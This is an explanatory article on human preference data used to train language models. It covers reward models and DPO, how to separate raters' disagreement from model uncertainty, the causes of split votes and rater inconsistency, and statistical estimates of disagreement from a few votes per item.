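# Measuring human disagreement on each prompt separately from model uncertainty in preference data

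## Preference data and the two uncertainties in it

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a person prefers. Developers of language models use them in the later stages of training, once a model can write fluent text, to steer it towards the responses people want. There are two kinds of uncertainty in using these data. People may disagree about which response is better, and a model trained on their choices may have seen too little data to predict what they would choose. Either can lead the model to predict a probability near one half that a person will prefer a given response.

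### How people's choices become data

To collect preference data, a person called the rater compares two responses to a prompt. Language models usually write the responses, and the prompt and its two responses together are called an item. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an item from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a suggestion to check a more recent source. The rater preferred the longer response, and that choice is the data point.

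In many interfaces, raters also record how strong their preference is. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in an online book on these training methods, describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so raters must choose one response. Raters can also score each response separately. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, they rate helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores serves as the preference. Developers often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which response won.

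The meaning of a vote depends on what the raters thought they were doing. Some projects give raters a detailed rubric. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, whose 3,603 raters, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, were told to follow their own opinion instead.

The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor because of cost. The paper lists this as a limitation, since repeated labels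 could have shown where the contractors disagreed.

Cost still shapes the data, because on a fixed budget a second vote on an old item means one fewer new item. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at roughly $500,000, and writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

### How models learn from the choices

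In the standard pipeline, developers first train the language model to imitate good responses that people have written. They then use the preference data to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the model from the first step.

Scores and votes are different things, and something has to connect them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

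P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both does not change it.

To fit the reward model, the training program computes both scores for an item, converts the gap into a probability for the response the rater chose, and charges a loss equal to the negative logarithm of that probability:

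loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all items, which raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets by without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal of the reinforcement-learning step: high reward, minus a penalty of strength β for departing from a frozen reference model. For any reward function there is an exact formula for the language model that best meets this goal. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the language model itself:

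r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π(y) is the probability that the best model assigns to response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model. Both responses in an item answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the language model in training now in the role of π, gives the DPO loss:

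loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting point. Each update is large when the model's implied scores put the pair in the wrong order and small when the chosen response is already well ahead. This weighting depends on the model's current scores, not on how many people agreed with the label.

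Both methods treat a vote as the toss of a weighted coin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to attach uncertainty to reward models, states the assumption that each response has one fixed score and all the randomness comes from the toss. Liu and colleagues point to a second assumption, that the coin is weighted the same way for every rater. Both assumptions still allow for disagreement, because a predicted probability of 0.6 can describe a population in which 40% of people would choose the other response. Whether a trained model predicts 0.6 depends on which votes are kept in the data.

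### Variance and entropy

Suppose three of four raters prefer response A and one prefers B. Two measures of spread recur throughout the study of such votes.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, and 75% of the votes are for A, the mean is 0.75 and the variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Variance works equally well on graded scores.

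Entropy measures spread over options, in bits. For two options with shares p and 1 − p it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which comes to 0.81 bits for the 3–1 vote. Both measures are zero for a 4–0 vote and reach their maximum for a 2–2 vote, at 0.25 for variance and 1 bit for entropy. They apply to a model's prediction as readily as to a set of votes. A reward model that gives A a probability of 0.75 has a predictive entropy of 0.81 bits, whether or not any people are split three to one.

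### What a single label leaves out

Most preference datasets can't be used to compute these numbers for people. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, observe that the major public ones either have a single rater per item or reduce several raters' judgments to one consensus label. A majority label records both a 4–0 vote and a 3–1 vote for A as a win for A.

Keeping one vote per item loses the information in a different way. If a quarter of raters prefer B, the single vote will be for B one time in four, and the record will then look the same as if everyone preferred B. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning the strength of preferences, tests it on MultiPref. Every item in that dataset has four votes, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The experiments trained on one of the four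 votes, drawn at random to imitate typical data collection, and tested on the official labels, which are majority votes.

Few datasets keep each rater's vote, as Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* when looking for some to analyse. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. HelpSteer2 first appeared with only average scores, though according to Xu and colleagues, a later update added the individual ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences* that the original release also left out items on which raters disagreed strongly, so the remaining data understate how much raters disagreed.

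The lost information is substantial. Jha reports that the two experts who judged the same MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test, excluding items on which every rater called a tie or had only a slight preference, and still found diverging preferences on about 39% of MultiPref items and 24% of HelpSteer2 items. Some of this disagreement is error, and some reflects vague prompts or differences in taste.

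Collapsing the raters' votes into a majority label changes what a reward model learns. Suppose three of four raters prefer response A. If the model trains on the four votes separately, the total loss for that item is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly 0.75, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1. If it trains on the majority label instead, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, without limit, which pushes the model towards certainty even though the raters disagreed. Other items and the finite length of training then limit the gap, rather than the split in this item's votes.

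### Four cases

Human disagreement is how much the answers of a stated population of raters would vary on an item. Model uncertainty is any spread or lack of confidence in a model's own outputs. Either can be high or low without the other, so it helps to name the combinations. The figures in this table are illustrative, and "known" means only that the model's probability for an answer matches the share of people who would give it.

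| Case | Share of people who prefer A | Model's probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| Known agreement: people agree and the model knows it | 95% | 0.95 |
| Missed agreement: people agree and the model does not know | 95% | 0.50 |
| Known split: people are split and the model knows it | 50% | 0.50 |
| Missed split: people are split and the model is confident in one side | 50% | 0.95 |

The question about South Africa's president is a natural candidate for known agreement. A question about an obscure programming language might be a missed agreement, if specialists would all pick the same answer but the training data held nothing similar. For a split, Zhang and colleagues offer the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, with one response of 356 words and another of 53. Some people want the detail and some do not. (A model can also be confident in a response that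 almost nobody prefers. That is ordinary error, and a test of accuracy will catch it.)

In the right-hand column, a probability of 0.50 fits a missed agreement and a known split equally well, and 0.95 fits both a known agreement and a missed split. An ordinary reward model gives only one score per response, so its output alone is not enough to tell which case an item belongs to.

Reward models do miss splits among raters in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 held-out items. One model, trained on the combined ratings, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average where raters agreed on a winner. The gap was 1.22 where raters diverged, and 1.34 where they diverged with strong feelings on both sides. Those two gaps should have been far smaller if the model had captured the disagreement, but they were larger even than the 0.86 gap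 for items that most raters had called a tie. Training on every vote separately did not fix the problem. The calculation for a single 3–1 item is therefore too optimistic a guide to whole datasets, where a model has to generalize to items it has never seen.

Confusing a missed agreement with a known split does more direct harm, because more data would help only with the missed agreement. Uncertainty that comes from a model's ignorance, and that more data could remove, is usually called epistemic. Uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew exactly how answers are distributed is called aleatoric. Ten more votes on the programming question would show that specialists agree, while ten more on the necklaces would only confirm the split that the model had already predicted.

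*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) demonstrates the difference between the two uncertainties with dice, whose true probabilities are known. The rolls stand in for votes, and a die's bias determines how much they vary. A language model read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, some informative and some not, and predicted how 100 rolls of each would fall. A small statistical model then combined each prediction with a few actual rolls. With more rolls, the estimated model uncertainty fell from 0.190 to 0.052. The estimated spread of the rolls themselves, on the same entropy scale, stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

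Lail then used human judgments to measure the effect of confusing ignorance with disagreement. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI, where 100 raters had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other, so the spread of opinion on every pair was well established. Lail hid most of those labels and compared rules for choosing which tenth of the pairs should receive more of them. Choosing by total uncertainty, which combines ignorance and disagreement, removed 8.2 units of error from the estimated spread of opinion. Choosing by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 with the same number of labels. A much simpler rule, choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far, removed 14.3, which was not statistically distinguishable from the result for estimated ignorance. The pairs were about equally unfamiliar to the language model, so the number of labels each pair already had was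 almost the only useful information for choosing among them.

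## What it means for people to disagree about a prompt

With enough votes, researchers can estimate how people are split on an item, but they can't tell why from the votes alone. Some people may want a short answer and others a long one, or half of them may have misread the prompt. A developer should respond differently to those two situations.

### Whose disagreement, about what, and when

Human disagreement belongs to a population, a question and a time. Changing any of them can change how far people are split.

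The population matters because tastes differ between groups. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and score the responses. They then ranked the models by each region's scores separately. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7b fell seven places in Asia and Mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. Other datasets draw on narrower groups. According to Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref's votes come from 189 people on the recruitment site Prolific, and HelpSteer2's come from roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States. A 2–2 vote in either dataset is therefore weak evidence about how people in Nigeria, for example, would split.

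How much raters disagree also depends on the question they are asked, even when they read the same text. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar pairs of responses were, and they agreed more about similarity of form than about similarity of meaning. In preference data, the responses are part of the question. The necklace prompt divides people when one response is long and the other short, but two short responses to it might divide nobody. Disagreement about a prompt, as opposed to an item, therefore has to mean an average over the responses that people might see, unless raters judge the prompt alone. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 raters judged prompts alone, scoring the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 without seeing any responses.

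The correct answer to the question about South Africa's president changed in 2018, but people's preferences can change much faster. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Not all of the other 32% were reversals, because a move to "about the same" also counted as a change. Participants repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better, but that difference could be chance because there were so few comparisons.

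### Five ways to get a 2–2 vote

Suppose four raters judge an item and split evenly. At least five quite different situations could produce that result.

One MultiPref prompt asks what concepts someone would put into a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses, and the other calls the question fascinating and helps. A rater who reads the prompt as being about a game will find the refusal useless, while a rater who reads it as a request for instructions may find the helpful response reckless. Both can feel strongly without either having made a mistake.

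Raters who are **indifferent** between two responses may still have to choose one. If both responses name Paris as the capital of France in nearly the same words, the votes can split in any proportion.

Raters can disagree about a prompt because they read it differently. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. In one response, the model introduces itself as robust and scalable. In the other, it imitates the program's command line and waits for input. Raters might prefer different responses even if they agree on which is best under each reading of the prompt. They can also interpret the rating criterion differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on whether preference data measure preferences at all, that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another.

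Some disagreement comes from careless error. In PRISM, models sometimes just repeated the user's message, and one rater gave such an echo scores of both 47 and 1. If two of four raters skim, an item with an obvious winner can end in a 2–2 split.

People may disagree about a prompt because they have no stable view of the responses. A PRISM participant asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the model declined to take a side. The participant gave that same response two scores, 87 and 54. The response could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what came to mind. Four people with similarly unstable views could split evenly one day and agree the next.

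The record for all five is two votes each way, and collecting more votes of the same sort does not help tell them apart. Suppose half the people in one population always choose A and the other half always choose B, while everybody in a second population tosses a coin. Four votes from four different people split 2–2 with probability 6/16, or 37.5%, in both populations, and a million votes would come out close to even in both. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves more generally that anonymous two-way votes identify only the population's average lean. To identify the kind of disagreement behind it, researchers need to ask the same raters the same question again and let raters abstain.

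A little algebra shows why repeats are so informative. Give each rater a personal probability p of choosing A, and suppose that the rater's two answers are independent draws with that probability. Write μ for the average of p across raters and V for its variance. Then:

chance that two different raters agree = 1 − 2μ(1 − μ)

chance that one rater gives the same answer twice = 1 − 2μ(1 − μ) + 2V

The gap between the two is 2V, which reflects only lasting differences between people. In the population of two fixed camps, different raters agree half the time and everyone repeats their own answer, so V is 0.25. Among the coin-tossers both rates are one half and V is zero. (If raters remember their first answer, they will look more stable than they are, which is why a delay is useful.)

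Ties and graded answers reveal indifference more easily. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas with language models, let people call a comparison a tie. Pairs of human judges gave the same answer 44% of the time and opposite preferences 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one judge had a preference and the other saw a tie. A forced choice would have turned some of those cases into apparent conflicts.

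| What lies behind the vote | Graded answers, with ties allowed | The same question later |
|---|---|---|
| Two camps | Strong preferences on both sides | Same answers |
| Indifference | Mostly ties or slight preferences | Ties again, while forced choices vary |
| Different readings | Often strong preferences on both sides | Same answers, unless someone clarifies the prompt |
| Careless error | Any grade | Answers vary, even on easy items |
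| No stable view | Any grade | Answers vary, but mainly on certain content |

Careless raters and raters without a stable view both change their answers, so some easy items are needed to tell them apart. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses as a check. Raters gave these pairs the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments, so general carelessness probably doesn't explain their disagreements on other pairs.

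Different interpretations are harder to detect. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give firm, repeatable answers, as a member of a camp would. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that no consistency check will catch this, and suggest interviewing raters or testing whether items work differently across groups. Reading behaviour may offer another clue. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters moved through the text of each item and found that re-reading was associated with agreement, while longer and looping paths were associated with disagreement. But a long path could mean careful weighing or confusion, so it cannot show on its own that raters interpreted an item differently.

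### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to explain disagreement in real preference data, using two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 items, and its raters could choose either response or a tie and mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 items with three to five raters each. For HelpSteer2, the researchers counted a one-point difference between a rater's scores for the two responses as a slight preference and a difference of two or more points as a significant one.

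Their test for diverging preferences required raters to disagree and at least one of them to have a significant preference. 39% of MultiPref items and 24% of HelpSteer2 items met it. Items with significant preferences on both sides, the best candidates for a split into two camps, made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 therefore has a smaller share of diverging items but a larger share of strongly opposed ones. This may be partly because the datasets record strength differently, since giving one response a 4 and the other a 2 is not quite the same as declaring one significantly better.

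To find out why raters diverged, the researchers studied 100 randomly chosen diverging items from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new items from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes. An item could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Group | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
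| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other errors | 14% | 24% |

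Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Safety and competing refusals appear only in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from a collection built around harmful requests. Errors in the responses account for a minority of cases, and these don't necessarily mean that a rater was careless. An error can be hard to spot, or two raters can notice it and disagree about how much it matters.

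The authors agreed moderately with each other on the causes. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the full sets of causes had to match. A second measure, which gives credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The samples are also small, and a share of 20% estimated from 100 items has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

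Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from things like response style and underspecified prompts, and that treating them as simple noise is a mistake. Their table supports a weaker claim. The labels are their own judgments of why other people disagreed, and they could see a difference in length whether or not it influenced anyone's vote. They coded only the items where raters diverged, so we can't tell how often responses differed just as much in length when everyone agreed. Plausible reasons to prefer either response also don't show that a given rater would prefer the same one a week later.

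### Raters who disagree with themselves

Survey researchers have worried for decades that an answer may not reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Converse called these answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later added the idea of constructed preferences, which people form when asked, based on whatever considerations are prominent at that moment.

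The researchers looked for both in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they collected pairs of near-identical prompts and responses that the same rater had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. The rate depends on what counts as a pair. A robustness check in the same paper, at the same similarity threshold, found 43,933 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent.

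PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers used seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 comparisons. The two ratings were at least 15 points apart in 240 of these (36%). But the researchers judged that four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. The other three pairs, whose prompts they considered equivalent, are the better test. In those comparisons, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

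In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to one request for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another. Even these two requests may not be equivalent, since the first mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximizing power output. Their average scores across raters were 79.6 and 64.7, so many people evidently saw a difference that the researchers did not.

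**The 44 repeats.** For a stricter test, the researchers narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to those with exactly the same prompt, response and model. This left 44 cases, with score differences of 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. They sorted the cases by hand:

- 25 non-attitudes (57%), where they could see no basis for a preference. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
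- 14 constructed preferences (32%), such as the response about Kanye West, where reasonable criteria pull in different directions.
- 4 measurement artifacts (9%), including the echoed messages.
- 1 genuine but unsettled preference (2%), about whether a model should agree with a political statement.

These percentages describe only inconsistent answers. The researchers had already removed every pair with scores less than 15 points apart, so the 57% does not estimate how many preference ratings reflect no real preference. The classification also depended heavily on content. A greeting gives people little to have a preference about, so an inconsistent score for one counted as a non-attitude almost by definition, and all 18 cases with generic content were put in that category. The researchers acknowledge that the classification was interpretive and that they could not observe what the raters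 were thinking.

Some of the 44 cases may also be identical replies shown side by side, rather than changes of mind over time. Kirk and colleagues describe how, after the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, raters saw two responses from the same model together and scored both. Short replies from one model can easily be identical. Several of the published examples are clearly from the middle of a conversation, including a thank-you message whose reply received both 100 and 50. Scoring identical replies differently would still be odd, but it would be weak evidence about how stable opinions are over days or weeks.

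**Consistent and inconsistent raters.** The paper's most consequential claim concerns harm ratings in PluriHarms, for which it defines inconsistency differently. The researchers had language models sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how widely the scores varied. The more consistent half of raters, those with lower ratios, gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half.

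This gap is large, but calling the second half inconsistent is questionable, because the measure may partly reflect how finely raters distinguish between levels of harm. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms by having a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, from benign to clearly harmful, and then selecting from the results, so prompts on one theme are supposed to differ in harm. A rater who marks everything about self-harm as dangerous will get a lower ratio than one who separates requests for safety advice from requests for methods.

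The paper also reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of five raters and checked whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to combine both comparisons, although only the first filters out inconsistent raters. Nearly two thirds of the prompts were also designed to fall in the middle of the harm scale, where a modest shift in the average is enough to flip a label. A useful baseline would be the number of labels that change when a random half of the raters is dropped.

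Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better statistical models of noise would not be enough to solve these problems, because an empty answer and an answer that depends on wording need different remedies, and because the errors lean towards leniency about harm. They also argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which persist among raters who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording. They concede that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in other preference datasets, or whether filtering on their measures would produce better reward models.

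### Real difference or failed measurement

A split vote may mean that people want different things, or it may reflect moods and misunderstandings. In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated their earlier choices 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, they would do so if all raters favoured the same answer to each prompt and each chose it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Four such raters would disagree on 59% of items, despite having no lasting differences. The study had ten people judging personalized answers, so it can't establish a rate for MultiPref or HelpSteer2. But the calculation shows that a high rate of disagreement is poor evidence of diverse values.

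Instability alone can't explain the disagreement, because some characteristics of raters predict their answers. Li and colleagues found that raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, and 6.9% once the model included combinations of traits. More educated raters tended to give lower scores, for instance, and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. The share for traits is best read as a rough minimum for real differences between people, since two people of the same age, education and politics can still disagree about how long an answer should be. Kirk and colleagues also found that differences between people persisted within clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as prompts about whether God exists.

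The two readings can also both apply to the same pair of responses. A long response and a short one may divide people with settled tastes, and may also lead an undecided person to choose differently on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn from. Whether that person's changes of mind should count as disagreement depends on the purpose of the measurement. They matter for forecasting the next vote, but much less to a developer who wants to know how many users a given style of answer would keep disappointing.

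Asking some raters the same thing twice, with enough time in between, would settle the question for a particular dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets mostly lack such repeats. They estimate that in a project with 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them would add $250 to the $5,000 budget.

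## Estimating disagreement on one prompt from a few votes

The size of a split is hard to measure, even leaving aside its causes. Researchers want to know how a population would divide on an item, but they usually have votes from only three to five people. Ignoring which response wins, four votes can split only three ways (4–0, 3–1 or 2–2), while the population can be split in any proportion.

### The chance that two raters differ

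Suppose k raters judge an item and a of them choose response A. The vote share is a/k, and it estimates p, the share of the whole population that would choose A. The entropy formula turns either share into a number of bits. A third measure is often easier to interpret, the chance that two raters drawn at random would choose differently:

D = 2p(1 − p)

D is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when people are evenly split. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, extend D to any number of options as 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. They also let raters answer "can't solve", which raises the ambiguity score even if everyone else agrees.

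The obvious way to estimate D is to put the vote share in place of p. This "plug-in" value is too small on average, because it amounts to drawing two votes from the sample with replacement. One time in k, the draw compares a rater with the same rater, who of course agrees. The cure is to count only pairs of different raters. Of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs, a(k − a) disagree, so the estimate is

D̂ = 2a(k − a) / (k(k − 1))

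Each pair of raters disagrees with probability D, so D̂ is right on average, whatever the true split. The plug-in value is D̂ multiplied by (k − 1)/k, so with four raters it is 25% too small on average.

| Vote of four | Plug-in value | D̂ | Entropy (bits) | How often, if people split 50/50 | How often, if people split 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 41% |
| 3–1 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 50% | 44% |
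| 2–2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 37.5% | 15% |

For the 50/50 population, the D̂ column averages 0.5, as it should, and the plug-in column averages 0.375. But D̂ is 0.67 on a 2–2 vote, and no population can have a D that high. D̂ has to be too high on 2–2 votes to average 0.5, because 4–0 votes always score zero.

Entropy estimated from a few votes has the same bias. In the 50/50 population, the average entropy of four votes is 0.78 bits, but the true value is 1 bit. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the standard approximation for the shortfall, (K − 1)/(2k ln 2) bits, where K is the number of options people actually use and k is the number of votes. With three raters and five such options, the shortfall is almost one bit. A correction can reduce the bias but can't remove it for every p, because the average of any estimate based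 on k votes is a polynomial in p and entropy is not.

Estimates of lasting differences between people also come out too low. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* estimates these differences from repeated answers, but the calculation also squares the overall lean of the votes. Noise in the lean inflates its square, which lowers the estimate. On a scale where two equal camps whose answers never change score 1, an estimate using four single votes is too low by 0.25 on average, however many repeated answers there are. The paper gives a correction, but its simulated tests used 512 single votes per question, far more than any preference dataset has.

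The last two columns of the table matter most for a dataset with four votes per item. Four raters drawn from an evenly split population will be unanimous one time in eight. They will be unanimous 41% of the time if the population is split 80/20, and 81% of the time if it is split 95/5. A unanimous vote is therefore only about twice as likely under a 95/5 split as under an 80/20 split. If a dataset contained equal numbers of these three kinds of item, about 40% of its unanimous items would come from populations where at least a fifth of people disagree with the winning response.

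### Borrowing from other items

If most items in the dataset are contested, the estimated disagreement for an item with a 4–0 vote should be above zero. Shrinkage achieves this by pulling each noisy estimate towards the dataset's average.

The beta-binomial model is a standard way to decide how far to pull each item's estimate toward the average. It assumes that each item has its own share p of people who prefer response A, and that each rater votes for A with probability p. The shares are drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The curve should be symmetric because the choice of which response to label A is arbitrary in preference data. A single number, α, then sets its shape. A small α means that people mostly agree, and a large α puts most items near an even split. The average D across items is α/(2α + 1).

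Take a dataset in which two raters of the same item differ 30% of the time, an illustrative figure. That makes α 0.75. Now one item gets a 4–0 vote. Bayes' rule adds the votes to the two parameters of the curve, turning (0.75, 0.75) into (4.75, 0.75), and the expected chance that two people differ on this item becomes

2 × 4.75 × 0.75 / (5.5 × 6.5) = 0.20

instead of zero. A 3–1 vote gives 0.37 instead of 0.50, and a 2–2 vote gives 0.42 instead of 0.67. Every estimate has moved about two thirds of the way towards 0.30. In general, the weight that remains on the item's own votes is k(k − 1) / ((k + 2α)(k + 2α + 1)), which grows with the number of raters:

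| Votes on the item | Weight on its own votes | Typical error of D̂ | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 79% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Typical error here means root-mean-square error. In this example, the true values of D have a standard deviation of 0.16 across items, so an unshrunk four-vote estimate has a larger typical error than guessing 0.30 for every item.

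If every prompt has four votes, shrinkage can't help find the most contested ones, because it moves every estimate by the same rule and leaves their order unchanged. Finding them requires more votes or some other information, such as a prediction from the text.

The estimate also depends on the assumed curve. Inoshita found that a single curve fitted badly on GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 raters each, because it mixed near-unanimous and split comments. A blend of several curves fitted better. But estimates of the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on seven broad emotions still ranged from 25.8% to 39.1% across estimators using the same votes.

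### A hundred votes per item

Datasets with many votes per item let researchers check small samples against something close to the truth. The best-known is ChaosNLI, which Lail used to compare labelling rules. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) describes how it was built. The team took existing test pairs on which the original five raters had split 3–2 or 3–1–1 over whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither, and collected 100 new votes on each pair. Another 1,532 items came from a related task with two options. Raters had to pass an entry test, which about 40% failed, and roughly one item in ten was a hidden check with an obvious answer.

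The new votes changed the majority label on 25% of the pairs from one source and 32% from the other. In two of the pairs, three of the original five raters thought the statement followed from the text. One text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the new raters split 50–50 on whether it followed that the person was "falling to safety". The other describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and 93 of the 100 new raters said it didn't necessarily follow that she was listening to music.

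These rates of change apply only to close votes. A population split 93–7 produces a 3–2 vote for the minority answer only about 0.3% of the time, but Nie and colleagues picked close votes from collections of about 10,000 items, which probably included some votes like this. The new raters also had different instructions and stricter checks, so not every change is due to chance.

More votes also revealed disagreement on items that had seemed unanimous. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels on each of 100 items where all five original raters had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, whereas the five matching votes had implied zero. Contested items from the same source averaged 0.80. Careless answers probably explain some of the entropy on the seemingly unanimous items, but they don't seem to account for most of the disagreement in ChaosNLI as a whole. In *Distributed NLI*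 (2021), the same team examined 100 items by hand and judged that only four had more than ten wrong labels and none had more than 16.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, drew smaller samples from the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI item to see how quickly estimates of disagreement settle. The entropy of three votes correlated at 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, rising to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with twenty. Three votes therefore captured about a fifth of the variation between items. A few votes might do better in an ordinary dataset with many obvious items, because ChaosNLI's pairs were all chosen for being contested, which makes their levels of disagreement harder to tell apart.

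Kohli also trained language models on these samples, using soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each answer. Training with three votes per item achieved 81% of the improvement seen with 100 votes in matching the distribution of answers, but only 51% of the improvement in ranking items by how much people disagree. Ten votes achieved 91% and 74%, respectively, and ranking needed 20 to 50 votes to reach a similar level.

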